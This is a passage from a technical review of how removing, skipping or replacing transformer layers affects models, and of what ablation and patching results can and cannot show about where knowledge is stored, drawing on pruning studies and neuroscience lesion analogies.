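Zhang, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, made this comparison for long stretches of layers, though not in language models. They studied three transformers that work out camera positions and 3D shapes from a set of images, each with 36 or 48 layers in the part under test. They removed every possible unbroken stretch in turn, 3,018 across the three models, and found that many early layers could be removed with little damage. They then removed one such early stretch and measured again how much damage removing other stretches did.

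With the early stretch of layers already missing, removing other layers did almost the same damage as before. The damage differed by 0.02 to 0.05 on average, on a scale where the worst single removal on each measure counts as 1, and the two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.97. If other layers had been covering for the missing stretch, removing them should have become more harmful. These early layers therefore seem to be removable because they add little, although an average over many stretches could hide one or two layers that had become more important.

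### A small change to the stream can matter a great deal

A less compute-intensive way to look for layers that add little is to run only the intact model and compare the residual stream before and after each layer. Many pruning methods measure the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, and remove the layers with the highest similarity.

Hinostroza and colleagues tested how well such similarity scores predict the accuracy lost when a layer is removed. They removed layers one at a time from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo models and measured the effect on ten datasets, leaving out the first two and last two layers, which are plainly important. The correlation between a layer's score and the effect of removing it was moderate in Pythia (0.46 in absolute value) and weak in Mistral (0.23) and OLMo (0.15). When layers were ranked by similarity, a layer's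 rank was wrong in 93.8% of cases and substantially wrong in 53.6%.

Layer 16 of OLMo is the clearest failure. It barely changes the direction of the stream, yet removing it lowered accuracy by 66% on average and reduced accuracy on one science test to chance. Hinostroza and colleagues also prove that, for any dataset, they can construct a transformer with perfect accuracy in which removing the layer that changes its input least makes every answer wrong. In their construction, later layers amplify that layer's tiny change, while other layers make large changes in directions that don't affect the answer.

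"Adds little" therefore has to mean that the layer has little effect on the model's answer. The length or angle of the vector a layer adds to the residual stream is weak evidence of that.

### Taking out up to half of the layers

The best-known removals of this kind are in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* by Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), who tested seven language models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers. To remove n layers, they cut out the block of n consecutive layers whose input and output pointed in the most similar directions at the last token. In most of the models, this block was among the deeper layers but did not include the last one.

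On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question that covers many school and professional subjects, the shortened models' accuracy stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The fall came after removing 45% to 55% of the layers in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. In Llama-2-70B, that means about 40 of the 80 layers could be removed before accuracy fell.

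Removing forty layers together gives stronger evidence than skipping each one in turn. If the layers had only been compensating for one another, removing them all would have lowered the score. Either the block as a whole contributed little that these questions required, or layers outside it made up for the loss.

Some of these results come from models that Gromov and colleagues trained again after removing layers, a step they call healing. They trained a small set of added weights on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text from the C4 dataset and kept the original weights frozen. Healing improved MMLU scores only modestly and slightly increased the fraction of layers that could be removed before the collapse. The flat stretch before the collapse also appears without healing, so the remaining weights in those models were enough to maintain the score without further training.

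Healing mattered much more when Gromov and colleagues chose the layers by a cruder rule, removing the deepest ones except the last. Without healing, accuracy fell quickly towards chance as they removed more layers, but healed models did almost as well as those shortened by the more careful method. They conclude that this training repairs the mismatch at the cut and doesn't teach the model new knowledge.

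This is plausible, because a few hundred million tokens of general web text are unlikely to reteach the material for an exam covering dozens of subjects. But it is hard to distinguish repairing a mismatch from relearning a computation. The added weights could replace the missing layers by learning a simple version of what those layers did. A good score after healing therefore shows that the missing layers' work was either unnecessary or could be relearned with little training.

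### Dropping and swapping single layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, removed one layer at a time without further training. They also tried a gentler intervention, swapping two neighbouring layers. In the main tests, they ran four GPT-2 and four Pythia models on a million tokens of varied text and measured how often each model's top prediction stayed the same.

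Lad and colleagues report that the models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions when a layer was removed. The main exception in every model was the first layer, which they regard as an extension of the embedding. Without it, the models spread their predictions thinly over many tokens. The models were also sensitive to losing the last layers, and least sensitive to losing the middle ones.

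Swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than dropping one. After a swap, both layers still run, but each receives a slightly different input. The extra harm from dropping a layer shows that it normally contributes something, even in the robust middle of the model, though the small harm from swapping means this contribution doesn't depend much on the exact order. Lad and colleagues suggest that redundancy or self-repair explains the robustness, but neither experiment includes the joint removals that would test this.

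The results also depend on how much text the model must produce. If a shortened model agreed with the original on 95% of tokens and the disagreements were independent, it would reproduce a 50-token answer exactly only about 8% of the time. Many token differences are harmless, so an answer that doesn't match exactly could still be right.

### Attention layers are easier to remove than MLP layers

Skipping a whole transformer layer removes both its attention and MLP sublayers. In *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed them separately. Removing half of LLaMA-3-70B's attention sublayers made it 43.4% faster and reduced its performance by only 1.8%. Removing MLP sublayers severely reduced performance, because the model became much worse at telling tokens apart.

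He et al. also found redundant attention layers throughout training and even in models with random weights. A model with random weights hasn't learned anything, so its redundancy can't come from one component learning to cover for another. This suggests that the redundant layers add little. The researchers attribute the redundancy to attention that concentrates on few tokens, token vectors that have become too similar, and attention outputs that are small relative to the residual stream.

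These causes may not explain all the redundancy in a trained model. In the Hydra study, attention layer 20 partly compensated for the loss of layer 18. A layer with a small average output may also have a large effect on a few prompts. To find out how much each cause contributes, a researcher could remove half the attention layers and measure whether the remaining ones become more important.

### Knowledge questions, reasoning and generation

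Gromov and colleagues noticed that MMLU accuracy stayed flat while the models' predictions of ordinary text got steadily worse. They considered two explanations. Deep layers might matter for complicated computations but not for recalling knowledge, or they might matter whenever a model has to write many tokens before it answers.

To compare these, they gave shortened versions of Llama-2-70B three more tests. The first was MMLU again, with the model writing out its reasoning before each answer. Accuracy still stayed flat over a wide range of removals, so producing many tokens was not enough to lower it. Performance on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell as soon as they removed any layers. So did performance on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage. They took this as early evidence that the deeper layers do more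 for reasoning than for knowledge.

How soon accuracy falls on HellaSwag depends partly on which layers are removed. Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the test on LLaMA-3-8B, choosing layers by how much their removal lowered accuracy on HellaSwag's own training questions. Accuracy stayed above 75% with 22% of the layers gone. When they instead chose layers by similarity, as Gromov and colleagues had done, performance fell much sooner. So the immediate fall that Gromov and colleagues found doesn't show that every layer is necessary for this kind of question. However, the two studies used different models, and the better result came from choosing layers specifically for HellaSwag.

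The maths result has more support. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed single layers and tested the models on GSM8K maths problems, programming and summarising news articles. Performance fell far more on maths and programming than on summarising, and the most damaging layers to remove differed between Qwen and Mistral models. Summarising also requires a long output, so length alone can't explain the difference. Part of the gap may come from how strictly each task is scored, even if the same amount of information has been lost, because one wrong digit or variable name can ruin a solution, while a summary can still be good after many changes of wording.

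### Are late layers or early layers easier to remove?

Gromov and colleagues found that deep layers were the easiest to remove. Kim and colleagues found that methods based on text prediction mostly selected an unbroken run of middle-to-late layers for removal in three models with 8 billion parameters. But *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) reports nearly the opposite for two much larger 80-layer models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct.

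Chen and Wei removed one layer at a time and measured the model's perplexity on C4 text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It is 1 for perfect prediction and doubles when the typical probability given to the correct next token halves. The first few layers were essential, and removing one of them raised perplexity above 10,000. Among the remaining layers, removing deeper ones did more damage. Chen and Wei conclude that the shallower of these remaining layers are more redundant.

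The number of layers removed at once could explain part of the conflict with Gromov and colleagues, who removed whole blocks. When an early layer is missing, dozens of later layers can respond to the loss, but few can when a late layer is missing. Removing single layers could therefore make early layers look dispensable even if removing many of them at once would seriously harm the model. Chen and Wei didn't remove whole blocks, so their results leave open whether a long early block would be any easier to remove than a late one.

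The two studies also used different metrics. Late layers may adjust the probabilities of many tokens without changing which of four exam answers ranks first. Such adjustments would affect perplexity but not MMLU accuracy. This would fit Csordás and colleagues' finding that skipping late layers of Llama 3.1 70B changed its output probabilities about as much as skipping early ones.

Neither difference explains the conflict with Kim and colleagues, who also used C4 perplexity. One of their methods scores each layer by the damage from removing it alone, the same quantity Chen and Wei measured, and then removes the lowest-scoring layers. In the smaller models, these were mostly middle-to-late layers.

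The remaining possible causes are the models and their training. Instruction tuning seems an unlikely cause, because Chen and Wei saw the same rise with depth in two models they trained on 250 billion tokens of text. One used the standard arrangement, which normalises the input to each attention and MLP layer. The other also normalised the residual stream after each addition. The rise therefore doesn't depend on that choice either, although removing shallow layers did more damage in the second model.

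Depth remains a possible explanation, since the deeper model has 80 layers and LLaMA-3-8B has 32. Another is the amount of training relative to model size. Gromov and colleagues suggest that small models may have less redundancy because they have trained on more text for their size, but they didn't test this. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to run the same single and joint layer removals on models that differ only in depth or only in relative amount of training.

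Chen and Wei also say that the standard arrangement weakens what deeper layers contribute. This can be consistent with the damage they found if the late layers make small but important changes, as layer 16 does in OLMo.

The position of removable layers also depends on what comes before them. In the vision models that Zhang and colleagues studied, a separate image encoder processes the images before the first tested layer, whereas the early layers of a language model start from only the token embeddings. This difference could explain why so many early layers in the vision models were removable, although Zhang and colleagues consider the cause unknown.

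### The choice of what to preserve

A researcher who wants to remove seven layers has to decide what the shortened model should still do well. In pruning, this decision is made through calibration, or scoring candidate removals on a sample of text or questions. Kim and colleagues compared two kinds of calibration in LLaMA3 8B, LLaMA3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The first selected the layers whose removal raised perplexity on C4 the least. The second was meant to preserve the likelihood margin between right and wrong answers to commonsense questions.

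Calibrating on perplexity led to removing the run of middle-to-late layers, while calibrating on answer margins spread the removals more widely. The table gives C4 perplexity after removing seven layers by the simplest method, which scores each layer separately.

| Model | Intact | Layers chosen by perplexity | Layers chosen by answer margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 8B | 8.3 | 16.7 | 31.3 |
| LLaMA3.1 8B | 8.4 | 16.7 | 110.9 |
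| Qwen3 8B | 13.7 | 22.2 | 4,883 |

The last Qwen model is close to useless for predicting ordinary text, yet it answered 55% of questions correctly across six commonsense and reading tests, compared with 74% for the intact model and about 38% for guessing. Its seven missing layers were therefore partly redundant for those questions, but not for predicting general text. Removing even the layers that looked most redundant by perplexity doubled the two Llama models' perplexity on C4.

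Kim and colleagues conclude that redundancy depends on the calibration and is not a fixed property of a model's layers. Their experiment doesn't show which part of the calibration is responsible, because they changed the text and the score together. Measuring perplexity on the commonsense questions would help separate their effects. They also used one random sample of 64 texts or questions for each calibration, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

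Hinostroza and colleagues kept the measure the same and found that the effect of removing a layer also depends on the task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo cut accuracy by about 41% on maths problems but by only about 1% on programming tasks. Removing layer 23 of Mistral improved the maths result by about 25% and worsened the programming result by about 6%. Similarity scores barely vary between datasets, so a researcher relying on them would wrongly conclude that the same layers are dispensable for every task.

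The method used to search for the best combination of layers made less difference to perplexity. Removing seven layers from LLaMA3 8B using a simple ranking of single layers gave an average perplexity of 19.35 over three text collections, and none of the six more elaborate methods did better. With nine layers removed, the best of those six reached 25.77, compared with 28.46 for the simple ranking. Elaborate searches are expected to have an advantage because the losses from removing layers separately generally don't add up to the loss from removing them together. In this model, single removals are a fair guide to the effect of removing a few layers together, but they become a worse guide as the number of layers grows.

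### Replacing a layer with a simpler one

Skipping a layer is only one way to do without it. We can write several of the alternatives in the same form:

stream after the gap = W · stream before the gap + b

Skipping a layer sets W to the identity matrix and b to zero, which leaves the stream unchanged. Mean ablation instead sets b to the layer's average output, and optimal ablation sets it to the constant that does the least harm. A fitted affine map also allows W to change, so it can rotate and stretch the stream. Resample ablation doesn't fit this form because the vector it adds comes from another prompt and changes with each replacement.

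A researcher can skip a layer, replace it with the best constant, or replace it with the best affine map. Each option includes the previous one as a special case, so if the researcher chooses the constant and the map to minimise the same loss, the damage can only stay the same or fall at each step. A layer can therefore look indispensable when skipped but removable when replaced with something simple. This also limits comparisons between studies. Lad and colleagues used zero ablation so that dropping a layer would be comparable with swapping layers, while McGrath and colleagues used resample ablation in the Hydra study. Neither set of results shows what the other replacement would have done.

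Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, tested affine maps in eight transformers that predict missing labels in tables. They recorded the residual stream before and after a run of layers in the intact model, at up to 500 positions, and fitted the map that best turned the first recording into the second. The fit required no labels and no changes to the model's weights.

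In every model, replacing half of the layers with one such map lowered the area under the ROC curve by at most 0.002 for the median dataset. With only one layer left, three of the models stayed within a median of 0.007 of their original score. When Cannistraci and Vogt skipped the same layers without the map, most of the models fell to chance.

The missing layers were therefore doing something essential, and no other layer compensated when they were removed without a replacement. But most of what they did was simple enough for a single linear map to imitate. That simplicity made them replaceable, which is different from adding little or having a backup. The map contains information about the layers it replaces, because the researchers fitted it to those layers' outputs.

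Two of the models, TabPFNv2 and LimiX-16M, apply attention across both the rows and the columns of a table. Each had one layer that the map couldn't imitate well, the first in TabPFNv2 and the fourth in LimiX-16M. Keeping only one layer also reduced performance more on larger datasets. For the six other models, the average drop was greatest, at 0.128, on a dataset whose labels follow a logical rule. As in the language models, the similarity between layers' vectors was a poor guide to which layers could be replaced. The last layer of TabICL produces vectors unlike those of any other layer, yet the map could replace it completely.

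These results may help explain why most of the tabular models never recovered when Rezaei Balef and colleagues skipped early layers. Some of the damage may come from losing a linear change of format that later layers need and cannot restore themselves, although a linear map could.

Fitted maps also worked in the vision models. Zhang and colleagues replaced 18 of the 48 tested layers in one model with linear maps, and the average error in camera position rose only from 0.31 to 0.33 metres. For language models, Oskin estimates that about three quarters of what a layer adds to the stream is a fixed linear function of its input, whatever token the model is about to predict. Skipping a layer removes this fixed part and everything specific to the prompt. A linear map could restore the fixed part, but a particular answer might still depend on the remaining quarter.

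### When accuracy stays flat while the margin shrinks

Suppose the right answer to a question outscores its closest rival by 4, and removing each layer reduces that lead by 0.3. After 13 removals the lead is 0.1, and the model still answers correctly. One more removal makes it wrong. If most questions in a test were like this one, accuracy would stay high and then collapse, even though each removal reduced the lead by the same amount.

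The sudden fall on MMLU in Gromov and colleagues' experiments may be partly of this kind. In the healed models, the loss on C4 rose slowly and steadily through the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. Without healing, the loss also jumped at about that point, so those models did break down there. In both cases, a flat accuracy curve is weak evidence that the layers removed before the fall contributed nothing. The logit margin on each question would show whether those layers had contributed.

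*Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) uses a related measure, a decision margin, to study how models fail as they lose layers. It removes layers step by step and recalculates the importance of the remaining layers at each step, which accounts for how each removal changes what the others do. Most of its tests are multiple choice, so the margin usually concerns a short list of possible answers.

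Choosing the right answer from a list is easier than writing it unaided. If the right answer has a logit of 9, the other options have at most 7, and some word not on the list has 10, the model will choose correctly when given the list but write something else without it. Removing layers can cause this by leaving the right answer with a lower logit than an unlisted word but a higher one than the other options.

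*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found many cases in which a pruned language model could still choose the right answer from a list but could no longer write it. The study used questions that the original model could answer both ways. Pruning had this effect on 12% of the questions in English, 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. A multiple-choice test alone would not detect these failures.

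## What a redundancy score implies about where knowledge is stored

A redundancy score is any measure of how much of an answer survives an ablation. A high score does not by itself show that many layers share the knowledge behind the answer, nor does a low score show that the ablated layer holds it. A model can keep its answer even if only one layer stores the fact, and can lose it even if several layers do.

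### One fact over two layers

Suppose a model's knowledge about Honus Wagner gives "baseball" a margin of 4 logits over its closest rival, and the margin would be 0 without that knowledge. Two layers, A followed by B, could produce this margin in at least four ways.

- **Copies.** Both layers store the fact, and either is enough for the full margin.
- **Parts that add up.** Each layer stores an association that adds 2. Layer A might link the surname to baseball, and layer B the full name.
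- **Steps that must both run.** Layer A stores that Wagner played for the Pittsburgh Pirates, and layer B stores that the Pirates are a baseball team. Layer B needs the team from A, and the team alone doesn't raise the logit of "baseball".
- **A relay.** Only layer B stores the fact. Layer A brings the name to the position where B needs it, as it would for any other athlete.

| Arrangement | Layers that store something | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both |
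|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | A and B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Parts that add up | A and B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Steps that must both run | A and B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Relay | B only | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The first three arrangements are all distributed storage, but the share of the margin that survives the loss of one layer is 100% for copies, 50% for parts and 0% for steps. Distributed knowledge can therefore produce any redundancy score. Ablating both layers helps distinguish them, because the interaction is +4 for copies, 0 for parts and −4 for steps.

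It doesn't help with the relay, which gives the same losses as the steps. Ablation alone can't show whether layer A retrieved information from its own weights or only passed it on, because in both cases ablating A removes information that layer B uses, and the effect on B is the same.

Testing more athletes wouldn't distinguish the two cases either. A layer that stores Wagner's team probably stores other players' teams too, so removing it would damage many answers, just as removing a relay would. The difference is that in the arrangement with steps, A receives only the name and adds the team, while a relay passes the name on without adding the team.

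The row for parts is also ambiguous. If both layers store the same fact and each adds 2 regardless of the other, the losses are again 2, 2 and 4. Losses that add up show that neither layer makes up for the other's removal, but they don't show that the layers store different facts.

### When the answer survives

The inference from a surviving answer to distributed knowledge has more premises than it first appears to have:

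1. The ablation removed the information that the layer normally supplies.
2. In the intact model, the layer was supplying knowledge that supported this answer.
3. Something made up for the loss, so the answer did not survive merely because it had margin to spare.
4. What made up for it was another component that supplied the same knowledge.
5. That component retrieved the knowledge from its own weights.

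Only if all five hold can we conclude that at least two places in the model store the fact.

The second premise fails if the layer contributed nothing. Removing a layer that stores nothing about Wagner leaves the answer intact, and the fact may be stored in a single other layer. This is a serious possibility for whole layers, since Zhang and colleagues found long stretches of removable layers in vision models, and removing them made the other layers hardly any more important.

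Repair by the final normalisation breaks the fourth premise, because the margin partly recovers although no component has supplied anything new.

The fifth premise is the hardest to check, because a later layer may recover the answer from information that is still in the residual stream. Suppose that only layer 12 stores Wagner's sport, and that it adds a vector representing "plays baseball". Layers 18 and 20 can both use this vector to raise the logit for "baseball", but normally only layer 18 does so. If a researcher ablates layer 18, the vector is still there, so layer 20 uses it instead, and the margin stays at 4 even though only one layer stores the fact.

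Ablating layers 18 and 20 separately and together gives losses of 0, 0 and 4, exactly the pattern for copies. It might seem that ablating layer 12 as well would reveal the single store. But consider a second model, in which layer 12 only passes on the name and layers 18 and 20 each store the sport:

| Layers removed | One store (12), two readers (18, 20) | One relay (12), two stores (18, 20) |
|---|---|---|
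| 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 and 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 12, alone or with others | 4 | 4 |

Every possible ablation of the three layers has the same effect on performance in both models, although one stores the fact once and the other stores it twice. To tell them apart, a researcher has to find out whether layer 12's output already contains the sport. One way is to train a decoder on that output for some athletes and test it on others. The decoder can't have memorised the sports of athletes outside its training data, so success would suggest that the sport is already present at layer 12, unless the decoder can infer it from something else, such as the kind of name.

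The backup name-movers in GPT-2 Small are an example of re-reading. Like the primary heads, they copy "Mary" from the prompt, so none of these heads needs to store the name.

### Lashley's rats

Neuroscientists faced the same problem with brain lesions a century ago. The psychologist Karl Lashley damaged rats' brains to find out where they store what they learn. In *Studies of cerebral function in learning* (1926), he recalls an earlier experiment in which he destroyed 15% to 50% of the surface of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and then taught the rats a motor habit. Neither the location nor the size of the damage affected how fast they learned, although there were signs that damage to more than half of the cortex slowed learning. According to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), he had concluded by 1950 that memories are distributed within functional areas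 of the cortex rather than localised.

The early result is weak evidence about where an intact brain would have stored the habit, because those rats learned it after the operation. Their performance showed what the remaining tissue could learn, just as a language model's recovery through further training after layers are removed shows what the remaining layers can learn.

In 1926, Lashley trained rats to enter the lit one of two compartments, then measured how well they retained the habit after damage to the visual part of the cortex. Rats with larger injuries retained less. This fits better with storage in parts that each contribute to the habit than with storage in full copies, since a rat with full copies would lose nothing until the last copy was destroyed. But larger injuries could also have harmed the rats' vision, or some general ability the task required.

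Lashley also realized that a rat might find the right compartment by another cue, such as the lamp's heat. To test this, he waited until the rat had entered the lit alley and then switched the lamps. The bulb in front of the rat was now dark but still hot, and the other was lit but not yet hot. A rat that turned back to the newly lit alley was following the light. Experiments on re-reading in a language model need a similar control, because the model may still produce the answer from information that the experimenter did not remove.

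### Substitutes that are not copies

Two layers may hold enough knowledge to replace each other on one prompt without being copies. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, distinguish redundancy, in which identical elements perform the same function, from degeneracy, in which structurally different elements do. Studies of transformers usually call both redundancy. The paper points out that degenerate elements may produce different outputs in other contexts.

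Training gives each component of a transformer its own weights, so two components are almost never identical. Substitution between them is therefore nearly always degeneracy in this sense. A pair of layers might give losses of 0, 0 and 4 on the Wagner prompt, and quite different losses on a prompt that names the sport and asks for the player. Chen and colleagues found this kind of variation in an image model, where the best substitute for an attention head changed from one image to the next. A claim that two layers both store a fact therefore needs evidence from prompts that ask for the fact in several ways.

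The distinction also explains why damaging several brain structures together can cause a greater loss than the separate losses combined. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (2020) attributes this to several structures each being able to support the same function, and the same explanation applies to a positive interaction between transformer components. According to *Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions* (2004), these structures may be active together during a task before any damage, or one may stay latent, and different people may rely on different systems for the same function. Ye's sorting models varied similarly, although they differed only in their random starting point.

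### What would make the inference from survival sound

To argue that knowledge is distributed because the answer survives ablation, a researcher needs separate evidence for each premise. For a late layer, a large direct effect on the margin in the intact model shows that the layer was contributing. Holding the normalisation divisor at its intact value rules out rescaling, and measuring the margin instead of accuracy shows whether anything made up for the loss. Ablating the layer together with the suspected substitute can then show that the answer depends on at least one of the two being present.

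We still need to know whether the substitute stores the fact or receives it from another component. To show that it stores the fact, we would need to find the cue (here, the name) but not the sport in its input, and the sport in its output. This evidence is never quite complete, because the input may contain the sport in a form the decoder can't detect. If we do find the sport in the input, we can conclude only that the model has more than one way to use the fact, and it may store it only once.

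This evidence would establish distributed storage only for facts that the model still answers correctly after ablation. Facts that it no longer answers correctly may still depend on several layers that each store a necessary step.

### When the answer collapses

The opposite inference, from a collapsed answer to knowledge in the ablated layer, also depends on several premises:

1. The ablation took away the layer's information and did no other damage.
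2. The model needed that information for this fact in particular.
3. The layer retrieved the information from its own weights.
4. No other layer stores a further part that the answer needs.

The first three would show that the layer stores some of the knowledge. The fourth is needed for the stronger claim that the layer is the only place that does.

The third premise is false for a relay, a component that passes on information it doesn't store. Layer A in the table stores nothing about Wagner, but the model can't produce the answer without it. The attention heads that bring information about Wagner to the last token are obvious candidates for relays. Removing them all would stop the model from producing the answer but leave the stored fact intact.

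Other layers do work that the model needs for any text, which violates the second premise. Chen and Wei's large models, for example, could barely predict ordinary text without one of their first few layers. Such a model will also fail to name Wagner's sport, so a researcher who tested only facts about athletes might conclude that the missing layer stored sports knowledge.

Testing other tasks as well does not fully solve this problem, as an experiment on a computer chip shows. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated the processor of an early Atari games console and applied the methods of neuroscience to it. They disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each of three games. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three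 games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others.

Removing some transistors stopped only one of the three games. These transistors implement simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that only that game happened to use. They pass the test of specificity, because the other two games still start without them, but Jonas and Kording call it grossly misleading to conclude that they are Donkey Kong or Space Invaders transistors. The processor reads each game's instructions from memory, so Donkey Kong isn't stored in its transistors.

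Similarly, a layer whose removal damages only answers to questions about sport might compute something that those prompts happen to require, perhaps because of how they are worded. Jonas and Kording suggest that their lesions would have meant more if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation. For a language model, the closest equivalent is a set of prompts that are as alike as possible except for the fact they ask for.

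The first premise fails when the replacement value itself does damage, because the model can then answer wrongly even if the ablated layer held nothing relevant. In Cannistraci and Vogt's tabular models, a single linear map made up for nearly all the damage from skipping half of the layers. This makes it unlikely that the skipped layers held a large body of irreplaceable knowledge, even though the researchers fitted the map to those layers' outputs.

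### What would make the inference from collapse sound

The easiest of these objections to address is that unnatural activations caused the damage. If the model stops giving the correct answer under zero, mean and resample ablation, and even when the activation is replaced with the constant that least harms performance, the choice of replacement is unlikely to be the cause.

To show that an ablation's damage is specific to one fact, a researcher must show that closely matched facts survive. This is difficult with whole layers, because a layer that stores Wagner's sport may also store thousands of other facts. Removing it would destroy them all, so a layer that does store the fact could look like one that every task needs. Intervening on single neurons or directions makes the comparison more informative.

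To show that a layer does more than relay a fact, a researcher needs evidence that the layer's output contains information about the fact that was missing from its input. To support the stronger claim that the knowledge is only in this layer, the researcher must also rule out steps stored in earlier and later layers. Ablation can't do that, because the loss is the same whether the other layers store a step or only pass information on.

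### Why patching and ablation can disagree

Activation patching inserts particular information into a run, whereas ablation only removes information, so patching seems to avoid some of these problems. Causal tracing, a well-known method for locating facts, is a form of patching. But a component can seem decisive under patching and unimportant under ablation. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves a theorem that explains how this can happen even if no part of the network reacts to the intervention.

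The theorem describes a network that chooses between two answers. Its score is a sum:

score(x) = base(x) + β₁·α₁(x) + β₂·α₂(x) + …

A positive score gives one answer and a negative score the other. Each term comes from a carrier, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in an amount α that depends on the prompt x. The constant β is how far one unit of that vector moves the score. Patching copies a carrier's amount from a donor prompt into the run on a receiver prompt, and ablation sets the amount to zero. The resulting changes in the receiver's score are

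patching carrier i: βᵢ · (αᵢ(donor) − αᵢ(receiver))

ablating carrier i: −βᵢ · αᵢ(receiver)

Patching therefore measures how much the carrier differs between the two prompts, while ablation measures how strongly it acts on one of them, so neither measurement bounds the other.

Khemais's example works for any number of carriers, as long as there are at least two. With three, suppose every β is 1 and each carrier's amount is −½ on the receiver and 1 on the donor. If the constant base is ½, the receiver scores ½ − 3 × ½ = −1 and the donor scores ½ + 3 × 1 = 3½.

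| Change to the receiver's run | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | Receiver's |
| Patch any one carrier | +½ | Donor's |
| Ablate any one carrier | −½ | Receiver's |
| Ablate any two | 0 | Tie |
| Ablate all three | +½ | Donor's |

Patching any one of the three carriers flips the answer, but ablating any one does not. A researcher who only patched would call each carrier decisive, while one who only ran single ablations would call them all dispensable.

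The carriers in the example are not redundant, although Khemais attributes the disagreement to redundancy among them. Ablating one carrier lowers the score by ½, ablating two lowers it by 1, and ablating three lowers it by 1½, so the losses add up exactly and the interaction is zero. The winning answer's lead is larger than any one carrier's contribution, so a single ablation doesn't change which answer wins. It looks harmless only to a researcher who records the winner and ignores the score.

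Patching and ablation both replace the carrier's amount, patching with the donor's value and ablation with zero. The change from patching always equals the change from ablation plus βᵢ · αᵢ(donor), so the two agree whenever the carrier is inactive on the donor prompt. The theorem is a precise version of the warning that the replacement value determines what an ablation measures.

The formulas also allow ablation to have an effect when patching has none. If a carrier has an amount of −1½ on both prompts, patching it changes nothing, but ablating it moves the receiver's score from −1 to +½ and flips the answer. A component that is equally necessary on both prompts would behave this way, as would a layer that stores a fact the two prompts share.

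### What the theorem assumes

Both formulas require the score to be a linear function of the final vector and every other term to stay the same when one carrier changes. The second condition excludes self-repair, so the formulas describe direct effects. Khemais also assumes that the carriers occupy only a few dimensions of the residual stream, but none of the proofs uses this.

The assumption that other terms stay fixed does not hold in real networks. For example, ablating an attention head changes the input to the MLP layer after it. Khemais derives the resulting error for the simplest case, an attention head and the MLP layer of the same block, with nothing after them. The error is zero if the researcher ablates only the MLP layer, because no other term changes. A full language model usually has many later layers and a final normalisation that makes the score non-linear.

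The theorem concerns ablation by editing weights, but it also applies to ablating a single component during a run. Khemais proves that removing a direction from the component's output weights produces the same later values in the network as removing it from the component's output during the run. In a test on five trained networks, the two methods differed by less than a hundred-thousandth of a logit.

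### The test on trained networks

Khemais trained small transformers, with four layers of four heads each, on a lookup task. The input contains three pairs of symbols, each a key and its value, and the network must output the value for one of the keys. A marker shows whether the key in the query is plain or has been replaced using a fixed substitution that the network must undo. The networks have no final normalisation, so the score is linear in the final vector.

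In one network, a patching search found that the MLP layer in the first block was enough on its own to change how the network read the key. Patching it flipped the answer in 85% of tested cases. After that layer was ablated, the network still answered correctly on 57% of the relevant inputs. Nearly all the errors came from reading a disguised key as if it were plain, so the ablation had removed the conversion of disguised keys but left the lookup intact.

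The difference is modest. The ablation caused errors on 43% of inputs, so the component does not look dispensable. The ablation also removed only the directions in which the component's output varied most between plain and disguised keys, and removing the whole output might have caused more errors. The result concerns one component in one network, so it doesn't reproduce the example in which several carriers are each decisive when patched but can each be ablated alone without harm.

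Khemais also treats a patch that overshoots the donor's score as a sign of redundancy. The patch in this network overshot slightly, moving the score a median of 104% of the way to the donor's. In the worked example, patching one of the three carriers moves the score by 1½ out of the 4½ that separate the prompts, or a third of the way, so the example doesn't predict an overshoot. In a purely additive network, a patch can overshoot only if the remaining terms together push the score in the opposite direction.

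Another of the trained networks provides a more striking warning about collapse. Khemais ablated one head in the first layer, then the same head together with the MLP layer of its block:

| Ablated | Plain keys | Disguised keys |
|---|---|---|
| One head | 93% read as disguised | 96% right |
| The head and the MLP layer | 99.7% right | 98% read as plain |

With only the head ablated, the network almost always misread plain keys, but with the MLP layer ablated too, it read them almost perfectly. The head therefore does not hold the ability to read plain keys, although the usual inference from the first ablation is that it does. Only a second ablation could reveal this. One explanation is that the MLP layer undoes the disguise, and the head normally stops it from doing so when the key is plain. The MLP layer would then convert every key when only the head is missing, and no key would be converted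 when both are missing. Khemais found such a clean reversal in only one of five networks, though a similar reversal appeared on some prompts in a network trained on a different lookup task.

Khemais also tested the additive picture on 39 combinations of ablated components in the five networks, comparing the answers it predicted with the edited networks' actual answers. The predictions were worse when the components affected one another more, with a rank correlation of −0.83. The first 14 combinations suggested a clear threshold below which the additive picture was reliable, but Khemais withdrew this threshold after it failed on the other 25.

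### The same comparison in a pretrained model

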